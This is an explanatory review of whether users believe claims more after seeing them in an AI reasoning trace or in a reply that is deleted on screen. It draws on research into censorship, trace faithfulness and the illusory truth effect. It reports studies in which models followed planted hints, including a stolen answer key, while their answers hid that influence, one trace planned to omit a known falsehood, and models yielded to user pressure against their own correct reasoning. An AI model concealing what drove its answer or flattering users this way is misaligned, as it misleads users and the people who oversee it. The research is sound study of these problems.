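# Does Seeing Content an AI Model Later Withheld Make People Believe It More?

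## What a withheld claim is, and what "more" is compared with

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generates text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Many current models are reasoning models, which generate working text to try out approaches and check results before they reply. Users can often read some of this working text, and it may contain statements that never reach the reply. Some products also take down a reply while the user is still reading it. In both cases, the user has read a claim that isn't in the finished reply, and the question is whether they believe it more because it was left out or removed. Psychologists have long studied processes that could affect belief in such a case. Repeated statements tend to feel truer, people struggle to disregard what they have already read, and forbidding something can make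 it more attractive. Applying that work to AI systems first requires definitions of "withheld" and "more".

### Trace, summary and answer

A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model generates before its reply, and the final answer is the reply itself. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, gives the length of traces as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The programmer Armin Ronacher writes that traces "really are just text". In OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss models, one special marker opens the trace and another opens the answer, and the surrounding software sends the two to different places.

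Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish the trace from the "reasoning representation", the form in which a user sees it. That form may be the full trace, a shortened version called a trace summary, or nothing. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes its "thought summaries" as condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a second model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. A claim in a summary may therefore contain words that the reasoning model never generated.

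The trace and the answer also serve different purposes. The same mechanism generates both, but Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens* that training shapes the answer for a person to use, while the trace only has to help produce that answer. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and they can add one word to the board before each reset. They would write whatever helped them continue after the reset, including abbreviations and half-finished results, without considering a visitor who might read the board later.

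OpenAI's guide includes a sample output in which the trace summary and the final answer differ. The query is "What is the capital of France?" The summary gives Paris, adds that the city is known for its history, art and culture, mentions the option of including "just a hint of that charm", and ends with a decision to reply directly. The final answer is a single sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. A user who saw both would have read a claim about art and culture that the answer omits.

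A withheld claim is one that the user saw in a trace or a partly displayed answer but that is absent from the final answer. A statement in a trace that nobody could open does not count, because it influenced no reader. A claim that the final answer keeps in weaker words does not count either.

### Five reasons a claim can go missing

In an invented case, someone asks a chatbot what helps with a cold. The trace contains the sentence "zinc lozenges shorten a cold by about a day", but the answer recommends rest and fluids and doesn't mention zinc. That omission could have come about in quite different ways.

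The model may have judged the claim false and rejected it later in the trace. Anthropic treats this as a normal part of reasoning, in which the model tries approaches, checks intermediate results and "abandons paths that do not hold up".

The model may instead have judged the claim only uncertain. It can also handle doubt without omitting the claim. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from factual mistakes. An answer containing "zinc might help a little" would have followed that advice and kept the claim.

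Third, the model may have cut the claim for relevance or length, as in the Paris example. The summary includes a preference for a reply "without any extra fluff" and no doubts about the city's art. A reader would be mistaken to take the omission as a sign that the claim was wrong or sensitive.

A model may also withhold a claim because of policy. If a developer instructed its model not to recommend remedies by name, for example, the model would leave out the zinc sentence whatever its merits. OpenAI says it hides raw traces partly because they may include reasoning about answers that would break its policies, and partly for competitive reasons.

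In the last case, an outside filter removed text that the model had included. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes refusals that the model generates, which arrive as ordinary text, from those that come from a classifier, a separate program that checks the output for forbidden content and can stop an answer partway through. Text can reach the screen before a filter has finished checking it. Microsoft (2023) described an option for approved customers of its cloud service in which the filter ran alongside the model, so some harmful text might already have gone out before the filter flagged it. A visible deletion occurs when software then clears text from the screen after the user has begun to read it.

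Visible deletion by a filter is the easiest of the five to recognise. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that whole responses were being replaced by the notice "Content blocked". According to the first post, the filter had previously stopped the text at the offending point and left everything before it in place. One user reported losing a fully displayed response to a prompt about a child eating ice cream with his mother in a café.

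A user who knows that a filter acted may still not know why. The notice quoted in *Responses constantly getting flagged?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, says only that the content "may violate" the company's terms or policies. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a different notice, which announces an extra check on such requests, and warns that the notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. Anthropic's system sends a category and a short explanation with each classifier refusal, but they go to the application, whose developer decides what the user sees. Anthropic also suggests that developers have another of its models retry the request, in which case the user may see no refusal.

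Readers can recognise the policy case only when the model openly declines. If the answer recommends rest and fluids without mentioning zinc, they can't tell whether the model was following a rule against naming remedies or just being brief. In that case, and when the model judged a claim false or uncertain, they have to search the trace for the reason, which can take patience. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long traces repetitive and badly organised, and several could not connect premises to conclusions once a trace contained corrections or branches. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lowest on every measure of interpretability among the types tested, and found them the most tiring. Someone who skims such a trace could easily read the sentence about zinc and miss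 its rejection forty lines later.

Even when a reader finds a reason in the trace, it may not be the real one. Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer, and Levy and colleagues review evidence that traces often fall short of this. They give the example of a program that computes a number sequence but adds ten to each intermediate result when writing it down and subtracts ten when reading it back. The final output is correct, but anyone who took the written numbers at face value would be wrong about every intermediate result. A phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise have a function in the computation that differs from its English meaning. "The model judged it false" is therefore shorthand for how the text reads, and a user can't tell from the screen whether the model did so.

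### More than whom?

"People believe withheld claims more" is incomplete without a comparison group, and there are at least three possible ones. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns people to four groups and asks each person how likely the zinc sentence is to be true, from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The averages below are invented.

| What the group saw | Average belief |
|---|---|
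| Never saw the claim before the question | 40 |
| Saw it in the trace, with no sign of its later fate | 48 |
| Saw it in the trace and knows that the answer left it out | 45 |
| Saw it in the trace and again in the answer | 60 |

The exposure effect is the difference between people who saw a claim that was then withheld and people who never saw it, which here is 45 − 40 = +5. The withholding effect is the difference between people who saw the claim and know it was withheld and people who saw it with no sign of what happened to it, which is 45 − 48 = −3. The remaining comparison is with people who saw the claim again in the final answer, and the difference is 45 − 60 = −15.

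With these numbers, "people who saw the withheld claim believed it more" and "withholding the claim made people believe it less" are both true, because they use different baselines. The exposure effect (+5) is the effect of seeing the claim at all (48 − 40 = +8) plus the withholding effect (−3). Researchers who compared only the first and third groups would find +5 and could easily attribute it to the claim being forbidden, when the entire rise came from reading it. Only the withholding effect shows whether people believe a claim more *because* it was withheld.

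The other comparisons are useful for other decisions. A company deciding whether to show traces at all needs the exposure effect, because users who don't see the trace never see the claim. If the choice is between stating a claim outright and leaving it in the trace, the relevant figure is the gap of −15. However, that gap combines the effect of repetition with the effect of presenting the claim as a final answer, because the fourth group read the sentence once in the trace and again in the answer.

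The numbers can be read this way only if two conditions hold. First, the claim must be the same in every group. In ordinary use, the claims that answers leave out will include more false ones than the claims they keep, so comparing belief in the two would partly measure how plausible the claims were to begin with. Second, the people in the third group must have noticed the omission. Someone who reads the trace and the answer but never compares them effectively belongs in the second group. If only a third of users notice, average belief among everyone who saw the withheld claim is 47, the exposure effect rises to +7, and the apparent withholding effect shrinks to −1, even though people react to the claim and to a noticed omission just as before.

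The second group is hard to create because most interfaces show the trace and the answer together. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) used a method that would work here. It gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in law school admission tests, along with AI help in one of three forms: the answer only, the answer with a trace summary, or a full trace with the answer hidden behind a button. Until they pressed the button, people in the full-trace condition had read the model's reasoning without knowing which parts of it the answer would keep. The experiment measured performance and self-assessment, not how far people believed particular claims, so it provides a design but no estimate of either effect.

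Even a well-measured withholding effect would be an average across different reasons for withholding a claim. A sensible reader should believe the zinc claim less on learning that the model rejected it, but just as much on learning that the model left it out to save space. It is much less clear what the reader should conclude if a filter removed it. An average of −3 could combine a steep fall in one of these cases with a rise in another. That is a good reason to tell participants why the claim disappeared, or at least to record what they assumed.

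### Belief, curiosity, wanting and trust

People discussing censored or deleted material tend to confuse four outcomes. Belief is the probability a person gives to a claim. Curiosity is the wish to know more about the claim or why it was withheld. The wish to obtain is a willingness to spend effort or money to get the text back. Trust is the person's opinion of whoever withheld the claim.

Complaints about vanishing answers show that the first two can occur without belief. In *Content may violate usage*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking ChatGPT for routine things such as an email about a survey deadline, seeing the drafts appear and then disappear, and starting to take quick screenshots before they vanished. In the AI Studio thread, a writer went through screen recordings of deleted scenes to guess what the filter had objected to. The first user plainly wanted the text,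 and the second was curious about why it was deleted. Neither can have come to believe it more, because a draft email and a piece of fiction are not things one believes. People who post complaints are not a representative sample of users, but these cases show that a rush to save deleted text is poor evidence of what anyone believes.

People's trust in an AI can also differ from how well they judge its output. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, trace summaries raised people's trust in the AI, but they scored about the same on the problems as the answer-only group. Lim and colleagues had 50 people compare six ways of laying out a model's reasoning. Participants preferred the versions organised into plans and subproblems, but plain step-by-step text better helped them find errors, and with the preferred formats they could have high trust and little willingness to check. Ratings of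 trust or liking therefore can't replace asking people whether they think a claim is true.

It also matters whom or what the user trusts. After a visible deletion, a user may think worse of the filter, or of the company that runs it, but no worse of the model whose words disappeared. Several writers in the AI Studio thread blamed Google's moderation and kept praising what its models could write.

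## How often and why answers leave out what the reasoning said

Final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning traces behind them, so nearly every answer leaves something out. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) classifies the steps in traces and answers using a scheme from education that separates, for example, remembering a fact from evaluating an argument. Evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in traces but only 5.4% of those in answers, while recall and the application of known methods made up nearly three quarters of the steps in answers. Most of the doubting and comparing stays in the trace, and much of it would only clutter the answer.

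Researchers have also counted omissions that look less innocent. Some answers don't mention a hint the model followed, and some answers to political questions avoid the political subject.

### Hints that the answer doesn't mention

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions, each with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the hinted option. Young then searched the trace and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

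| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Trace doesn't mention it | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The trace alone mentioned the hint in more than half of the cases, and the answer alone almost never did. Some imbalance is unavoidable because traces are long and 88% of them mentioned the hint. But if mentions in the trace and in the answer had been unrelated, the answer alone would have mentioned the hint in about 4% of cases, almost nine times as many as Young found.

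The share of cases in which only the trace mentioned the hint varied widely by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 23.7%. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 93% of the traces but none of the 819 answers mentioned the hint.

The kind of hint mattered too. In a companion study of the same models, *Lie to Me* (2026), Young gives the hints in full.

| Hint | What the prompt contained | Mentioned only in the trace |
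|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A statement that the model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 72.2% |
| Unethical information | An answer that someone had taken from the answer key without authorisation | 62.7% |
| Grader | A statement that the automatic grader expects this letter | 56.2% |
| Metadata | Tags that label this option as the answer key | 55.4% |
| Visual pattern | No added text, but the hinted option always in first place | 40.9% |
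| Sycophancy | The opinion of a Stanford professor | 38.7% |

Answers that followed the professor mentioned the professor more often than not. Most answers that followed the stolen answer key left the key out.

Keyword searches miss traces that refer to the professor in other words. They can also overcount, since the list for the consistency hint includes "consistent" and the list for metadata includes "source", and a trace of several thousand tokens may well contain either word for unrelated reasons. In the companion study, Young also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning in each trace depended on the hint. For the professor hint, Sonnet judged that it did in 53.9% of traces, whereas the keyword search had found a mention in 97.5%. Many traces evidently mention a hint without visibly relying on it, and leaving such a mention out of the answer isn't necessarily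 concealment.

The exam format is a bigger obstacle to generalising from these figures. Young read more than 60 of the cases closely and found that, for the models with the highest omission rates, the answer was usually a single letter, which leaves out the hint along with everything else. Much of the spread between 19.6% and 94.7% may therefore reflect how briefly each model answers exam questions, whereas people who ask a chatbot about a cold get paragraphs. Length limits cut off about another 6.5% of the responses (27% for Step-3.5-Flash), though Young estimates that this changed the overall rate by at most three percentage points. The study also includes no proprietary models such as Claude or Gemini.

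These answers leave out an influence on the answer, whereas the sentence about zinc lozenges was a claim about colds. The omitted sentence might be that the answer key has C, so the model will choose C. A reader who spots it has a reason to trust the answer less, but doesn't come away with a new belief about medicine or history.

But answers sometimes leave out factual claims as well as the hint. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash wrote in its trace that the right main bronchus, one of the two large airways into the lungs, is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left. It then wrote that this would make A correct, but that the answer key had C. Its final answer was "C". In one trace from gpt-oss-120b, Young found a stated plan to leave out the fact that option D was false.

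### Political subjects in DeepSeek's answers

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025), an audit of DeepSeek-R1, mainly concerns claims about the world. The researchers took 646 topics from the archive of China Digital Times, an organisation that preserves articles censored in China. In February and March 2025, they asked the model in Mandarin to comment on each topic. They used DeepSeek's API, which returns the reasoning trace and the answer separately.

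Twelve topics produced neither a trace nor an answer. Four of them triggered an error message and eight an empty reply. Nobody could have read a withheld claim in those cases, because the model returned no text at all. For the other 634 topics, Qiu and colleagues calculated a relevance score:

relevance score = (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the trace) × 100

If a trace used four of the words in the topic and the answer used one, the score would be 25. The score was zero in 72 cases, about 11% of the total, meaning that the trace named the subject but the answer used none of its words. Most of these cases concerned criticism of the Chinese government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. The rate of zero scores was highest for topics about the legal system, politics and history, and none occurred among topics about technology or the environment.

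The score counts words rather than claims. An answer could repeat what the trace said about an event without naming it, or use every topic word and leave out the one fact that mattered. The 11% figure is best read as the share of answers that avoided the subject. It probably excludes answers that stayed on the subject and left out only the awkward part.

To check whether DeepSeek-R1 does this with any subject, the researchers ran 20 topics unconnected with China, including the death of Queen Elizabeth II, global warming and "Florida Man". None scored zero, but if neutral topics had the same 11% rate, a sample of 20 would still contain no zeros about one time in ten. The typical scores are better evidence. They were higher for neutral topics than for sensitive ones, both for specific events (p = 0.001) and for broad themes (p = 0.029), and chance alone would seldom produce gaps that large.

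Qiu and colleagues also fed each trace to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general model, and compared its answer with the original. In answers about specific events, the words that often appeared only in V3's version included "transparency", "policy" and "fact", which looks like political trimming of the original. Part of the difference may just be V3's style, though, because "dimension", "objective" and "core", which are typical of a tidy essay, were missing from the original even more often.

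Later DeepSeek models gave more evasive answers. China Media Project (2025) asked three of the models sensitive questions in Chinese. V3 gave complete answers to 52% of the questions, the original R1 to 30%, and the May 2025 update of R1 to only one question (2%). American models have a milder version of this tendency. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's Oversight Board asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to criticise governments. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the government restricts political speech.

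### Answers that vanish from the screen

In January 2025 DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in Apple's store, and people outside China began to see answers disappear. In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) reports that when a user asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the app began typing information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope", with a suggestion to change the subject. It also deleted several paragraphs about human rights violations against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. A much smaller version of DeepSeek's R1 model, running on a laptop without the company's servers, answered questions on both subjects.

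*Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, describes the same behaviour in later tests. When the group's staff asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, the app named several scientists. It deleted the whole text as soon as it began to type "Liu", for Liu Xiaobo, the dissident writer who won the peace prize in 2010. A comparison of Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin as leaders also appeared and then disappeared.

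Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, measured such deletions. Over a week in March 2025, they put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese services in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, making 240 versions, and asked each version five times. They recorded both what appeared on the screen and the data the server sent to the browser. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi sometimes displayed an answer briefly, then replaced it with an error message. Doubao broke off partway and added a refusal, while Baidu's service hid most of the answer. DeepSeek blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once, and about 62% of its blocks came after the server had started sending an answer.

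By the time they were blocked, the answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average close to full length. Users could have read less than what reached their computers, because some of the text was visible only for an instant. The deletions were also inconsistent. Counting each service separately, Ablove and colleagues found 349 questions whose answers were deleted at least once, but only 29 whose answers were deleted in all five runs. A user who repeated a question might well have received the same information without having it deleted.

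Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* reports that in tests from November 2025, DeepSeek still began answers about labour rights and then deleted them mid-sentence. The testers inferred that one system drafts the reply and another checks it, but they couldn't see inside the service.

A year later, on 17 November 2026, AIthropology Lab asked DeepSeek whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts, as it reports in *The answers that disappear* (2026). The app displayed its reasoning as it worked. It had found 29 search results, opened five pages and begun to summarise them, noting that China's internet regulator lists the promotion of "extreme feminism" among the targets of its clean-up campaigns. When the researchers looked again, a one-line refusal had replaced the summaries and the reasoning itself. The lab tried nine models and saw text vanish twice, which is too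 few cases to estimate a rate but shows that visible deletion still happens.

There is less evidence about Western products. Ablove and colleagues tested only Chinese services, but users of Google AI Studio and ChatGPT have complained of vanishing replies, and Microsoft has described a filter that can act after text has been sent. These accounts show that deletion happens in Western products too, but not how often.

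### Is the missing claim more likely to be true?

How an omitted claim compares with the answer depends on which of the five reasons for omission applies. When a model considers a claim and rejects it as false, that claim is usually worse than the one in the answer. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tracks such rejections by cutting reasoning traces off at different lengths and checking how the model then interprets the word "some". The model EXAONE-Deep took it to mean "some but not all" in 61.5% of items after 128 tokens and in 17.9% by the end of the trace. People often use "some" in this narrower sense, so neither reading is simply false, and rejection is an imperfect sign of error.

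Exam questions allow a rough estimate of how often an option the model rejected is correct. Without hints, the 12 models in Young's companion study chose the correct option between 67.7% and 90.9% of the time. Each question had four options, so the correct one was among the three a model rejected in 9% to 32% of cases, an average of 3% to 11% for each rejected option. A reader who skimmed a trace and believed a rejected option would nearly always be wrong. Claims that a model omits because it is uncertain about them should be correct somewhat more often, but none of these experiments separates them from claims the model rejected outright.

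When a model leaves content out because it is irrelevant or would make the answer too long, the omission is almost no evidence of whether the content is true. Most omissions in the one-letter exam answers are of this kind, as is the omission of the true remark about art and culture in the Paris example.

The bronchus case fits none of the five reasons well. The closest is following a policy, since the model dropped the anatomy to comply with the answer key, and nothing in the trace refuted it or treated it as irrelevant. In cases like this, the withheld claim is the better one. All 10,506 of Young's cases end in a wrong answer by construction, so a reader would have done better to believe the trace wherever it supported the correct option. The answer may also contain bad reasons of its own. On a question about diabetes, DeepSeek-R1's trace contained reasons for the correct option, but its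 answer justified the hinted one with a mechanism that appeared nowhere in the trace.

Pressure from a user can have the same effect without any answer key. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models questions and then challenged each answer eight times, with expressions of doubt, appeals to experts or suggestions of a wrong answer. Their main model, Qwen3-32B, gave way on 12% of the questions in one multiple-choice set and 17.5% in another. When it first switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, about half of the traces still reached the correct answer, compared with 32% on arithmetic problems. In one exchange about where tonsil tissue is found, the user asked only "Are you sure?" The trace reached the correct option, C, again, but the model answered D.

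When the trace and the answer disagree, the answer is sometimes the correct one. The figure of one half covers only cases where the model had just switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, so the answer could not have been right. When Li and colleagues regenerated answers to match the option the trace had settled on, they turned more correct answers into wrong ones than the reverse. They attribute this to the traces, which under pressure also contained the wrong option the user had been pushing.

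If the reason is a policy, whether the withheld claims are true depends on what the policy forbids. A rule against discredited medical advice would mostly withhold false claims, while a rule that protects a government's reputation would withhold many true ones and may leave an answer that is worse than none. In the tests by Reporters Without Borders, Qwen described reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation". Someone who saw the paragraphs that DeepSeek's app later deleted would have been better informed than someone who read Qwen's full answer. How often withheld text is more accurate than the answer is unknown, because Qiu and colleagues compared the wording of traces and answers without checking the facts in either.

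Much of the text that outside filters are known to have removed was accurate. AIthropology Lab confirmed that the regulator's January 2025 campaign did target "extreme feminism". In tests by Ablove and colleagues, Qwen's service warned of "inappropriate content" and deleted a reply that correctly named Xi Jinping as China's leader. These examples are not a fair sample, since testers tend to ask questions whose answers they already know. A filter that reacts to a name or subject will remove both true and false sentences about it, and can remove unrelated claims too. When the list of Nobel laureates disappeared, the scientists' names were also lost, although only Liu's name seems to have triggered the filter.

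## Repetition and the feeling of familiarity

People who saw a claim before an AI model withheld it may find it more believable simply because they have seen it before. Psychologists call this tendency to rate previously seen statements as truer the illusory truth effect. It is the simplest candidate explanation for belief in withheld claims because it doesn't require readers to react to the withholding, or even notice it.

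Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977). They asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, on three occasions two weeks apart. The statements were plausible but obscure claims about subjects such as politics, sports and the arts. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, quote two of them: "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", which is false (capybaras are rodents). Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether true or false, while ratings of the others stayed the same.

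Most later experiments have two phases. In the exposure phase, people read a list of statements, often while doing a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, which may follow immediately or weeks later, they judge the truth of a list that mixes those statements with new ones. The effect is the average truth rating of the repeated statements minus that of the new ones. Researchers usually vary which statements each person sees twice, so that the repeated ones aren't simply more plausible.

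### Why repetition might feel like evidence

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in a statement. People have learned from experience that easily processed statements are often true, so when a second reading feels easier, they treat the ease as a sign of truth, even though it came from the first reading. Hassan and Barber cite supporting experiments that involved no repetition, in which people rated statements as truer when the font was easy to read or the speech was easy to understand. The effect can reverse if an experiment teaches people that fluent statements tend to be false.

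The referential account puts more weight on memory. A statement about zinc lozenges and colds activates what a person already knows about each, and reading it strengthens the links between them. When the person reads it again, the parts fit together better and the statement seems truer. This account is compatible with the fluency account, since a well-connected statement should also be easier to process. But the referential account also requires both encounters to convey the same meaning, which matters for reasoning traces. If one sentence connects zinc with shorter colds and another denies the connection, the shared words alone shouldn't raise belief.

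A third argument is that trusting repetition is often sensible. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* (Orchinik, Rand and Bhui, 2024) presents a formal model of a source whose statements are sometimes wrong. To illustrate the basic logic, suppose someone thinks the zinc claim is 40% likely to be true, which is odds of 2 to 3, and then hears it from a source that is three times as likely to state a given true claim as a given false one. The odds rise to 6 to 3, or 67%. If the source were instead three times as likely to state a given false claim, the odds would fall to 2 to 9, or 18%.

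The model therefore predicts that the effect will shrink or reverse when a source is mostly wrong. Orchinik and colleagues tested this with nearly 5,000 people, who saw a list of news headlines that was either three-quarters true or three-quarters false. Repetition raised belief much less in the mostly false list, and *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reports that most people in that condition showed no effect. Even where the effect appeared, it was modest, averaging about one to four points on a 100-point scale.

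This defence of repetition doesn't apply well to a reasoning trace. Newspapers that report the same claim may have checked it separately, but a model can repeat a claim within a trace without ever checking it. The exam results in Young's companion study also imply that when a model considers a multiple-choice option in its trace and rejects it, that option is nearly always wrong. Readers with enough experience of traces might learn to discount what they find there, but people who only read one occasionally have had little chance to.

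### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies published from 1977 to 2025, with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. The estimated average effect was g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44) after correcting for a shortage of small studies with weak or negative results.

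The statistic g is the difference between the two average ratings divided by their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, people's average ratings of new statements had a standard deviation of 0.67 on a six-point scale. With that spread, a g of 0.37 is a rise of about a quarter of a point, a small increase that seldom turns a disbeliever into a believer. If one randomly picked one person's average rating of repeated statements and another person's average rating of new ones, the first would be higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

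The effects also vary widely around the average. Based on the variances Ye and colleagues report, the underlying effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.45 around the mean of 0.37. If they follow a bell curve, repetition would lower belief in about one experimental set-up in five. Some of that spread may come from differences in how precisely studies measured belief, but it is too wide to assume an effect of 0.37 in a new setting such as a chatbot. The study features the researchers coded explained about 37% of the variation between studies.

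Another difference is that the exposure effect for withheld claims compares people who saw a claim with people who never did, while almost all the experiments compare repeated and new statements judged by the same person. A familiar statement may stand out more in a list where half the entries are unfamiliar. Only five of the 366 effect sizes came from separate groups. Their average was 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is compatible with both no effect and an effect larger than the overall average.

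### What happens at the first reading

Much of the variation that the review could explain came from the exposure phase. The table gives the average effect in Ye and colleagues' subgroups.

| What differed | Condition | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Task at first exposure | Reading or listening only | 0.47 |
| | Unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| | Judging truth | 0.10 |
| Cue to truth at first exposure | None | 0.43 |
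| | Cue that the statement was true | 0.70 |
| | Cue that the statement was false | −0.18 |
| Warning before exposure that some statements may be false | None | 0.44 |
| | Given | 0.34 |
| Time on screen at first exposure | 5 seconds or less | 0.39 |
| | More than 5 seconds | 0.48 |
| | Reader's own pace | 0.34 |
| Delay before the test | None | 0.46 |
| | Minutes to a day | 0.33 |
| | Two days to a week | 0.36 |
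| | More than a week | 0.25 |

These averages don't adjust for other differences between the studies, but the task and the cues remained important in an analysis that did. General warnings made no reliable difference, whether given before the first reading or before the test (0.38 with a warning and 0.37 without). Display times above five seconds were associated with larger effects, though that result weakened under different assumptions about missing data.

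Cues that a statement was false made the average effect slightly negative, meaning people rated those statements as less true than new ones. The type of cue seems to matter a great deal. Feedback at the end of the exposure phase reduced the effect by 1.12, a sign that the source was unreliable by 0.73, and a qualifier such as "it is unlikely that…" by 0.57, each more than enough to cancel an effect of 0.43.

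Explicitly labelling a claim "false" can remove the effect, but not reliably. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which labels saying that fact-checkers disputed a claim had little impact, while explicit "false" labels eliminated the effect. In their own exploratory analysis, however, labels on false statements made no reliable difference (a change of 0.04, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.38). That estimate rests on only five effect sizes, and the one for feedback at the end rests on seven, so neither is conclusive. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) cite experiments in which the effect persisted even though people had been told explicitly which statements were true and which were false.

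One reason may be that people who are only reading don't use labels much. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* (2025), Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues showed 527 people statements about products with invented brand names. Some statements carried a bright red "Advertising" banner, some a dark blue "Study" banner, and some no source. People later rated the repeated statements as truer than new ones, and the banners made no significant difference. In a second experiment, 519 people also judged whether the statements were true when they first saw them. This time repetition had no significant effect, and people rated the repeated advertising claims as slightly less true than the other repeated statements. Bell and colleagues suggest that judging a statement attaches a mental "true" or "false" tag to it, which people can sometimes retrieve later instead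 of relying on fluency.

Experience in deciding whether to remove posts evidently didn't protect content moderators from the effect of repetition, though it might be expected to make them attach such tags out of habit. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, during their working day. The moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, did another task, and then judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 45.3% of the new headlines and 48.5% of the repeated ones as true, a rise of 3.2 percentage points, or 7.1% in relative terms. The rise was similar for true and false headlines.

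In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some judged how accurate the headlines were, rather than how interesting, when they first saw them. For this group, repetition no longer raised belief in the false headlines. Surveys of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines gave the same result.

How much this helps chatbot users depends on what they already know. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (2020), Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh showed students falsehoods such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard", then used a final quiz to find out which correct answers each student knew. When students judged each statement's truth on first seeing it, repetition didn't raise their belief in falsehoods they knew enough to catch, and this benefit lasted at least two days. When they didn't know the correct answer, repetition still raised belief, from 3.87 to 4.02 on a six-point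 scale in one experiment.

This result is discouraging because people usually ask a chatbot questions when they don't know the answer. But it conflicts with the second experiment by Bell and colleagues, in which judging truth removed the effect for products that nobody could have known about. Their sample was several times larger, and the average of 0.10 across all studies with a truth-judging task suggests that the protection is substantial even if it isn't complete. The protection may not last, since Bell and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect returned after a week, presumably because people had forgotten their first judgement.

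### More readings, and longer gaps

Ye and colleagues excluded studies in which people saw a statement several times before the test. The best guide to the effect of such repetition is Hassan and Barber, who showed people trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and asked for truth ratings a week later. On the six-point scale, new statements averaged 3.76, those seen once 4.27, those seen three times 4.51, and those seen nine times 4.69. In a second experiment, the average rose from 3.64 for new statements to 4.26 after one showing and 4.78 after nine, but only to 4.87 after 27.

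The first exposure thus raised belief more than any later one, and each further repetition added less, in a close to logarithmic curve. The samples were small (51 and 57 people), and the statements were isolated facts with no apparent purpose. Hassan and Barber also describe an earlier experiment in which a newspaper interview repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times. The repetition raised belief directly, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered belief.

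The pooled studies show no clear pattern with delay, but most of them differ in other ways too. Henderson and colleagues tested the same people at four intervals. The 567 British adults whose data they analysed sorted 64 trivia statements by topic, then rated the truth of some of them, along with new ones, immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Each test used different statements. On a seven-point scale, participants on average rated repeated statements truer than new ones by 0.68 points immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. The share of people who rated the repeated statements higher fell from 75% to 61%.

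After a month, about a fifth of the original effect remained. That is small, but it came from one reading of a sentence that participants had no reason to remember.

### From a list of trivia to a reasoning trace

None of these experiments used a reasoning trace, but their conditions are fairly close to those of reading one. In the earlier example about colds, the user skims the trace while waiting for the answer and reads "zinc lozenges shorten a cold by about a day" without asking whether it is true. This resembles the reading-only condition, where the average effect was largest. Skimming can also weaken the effect, because a sentence the user skips gives no exposure and one that scrolls past in a second may give very little.

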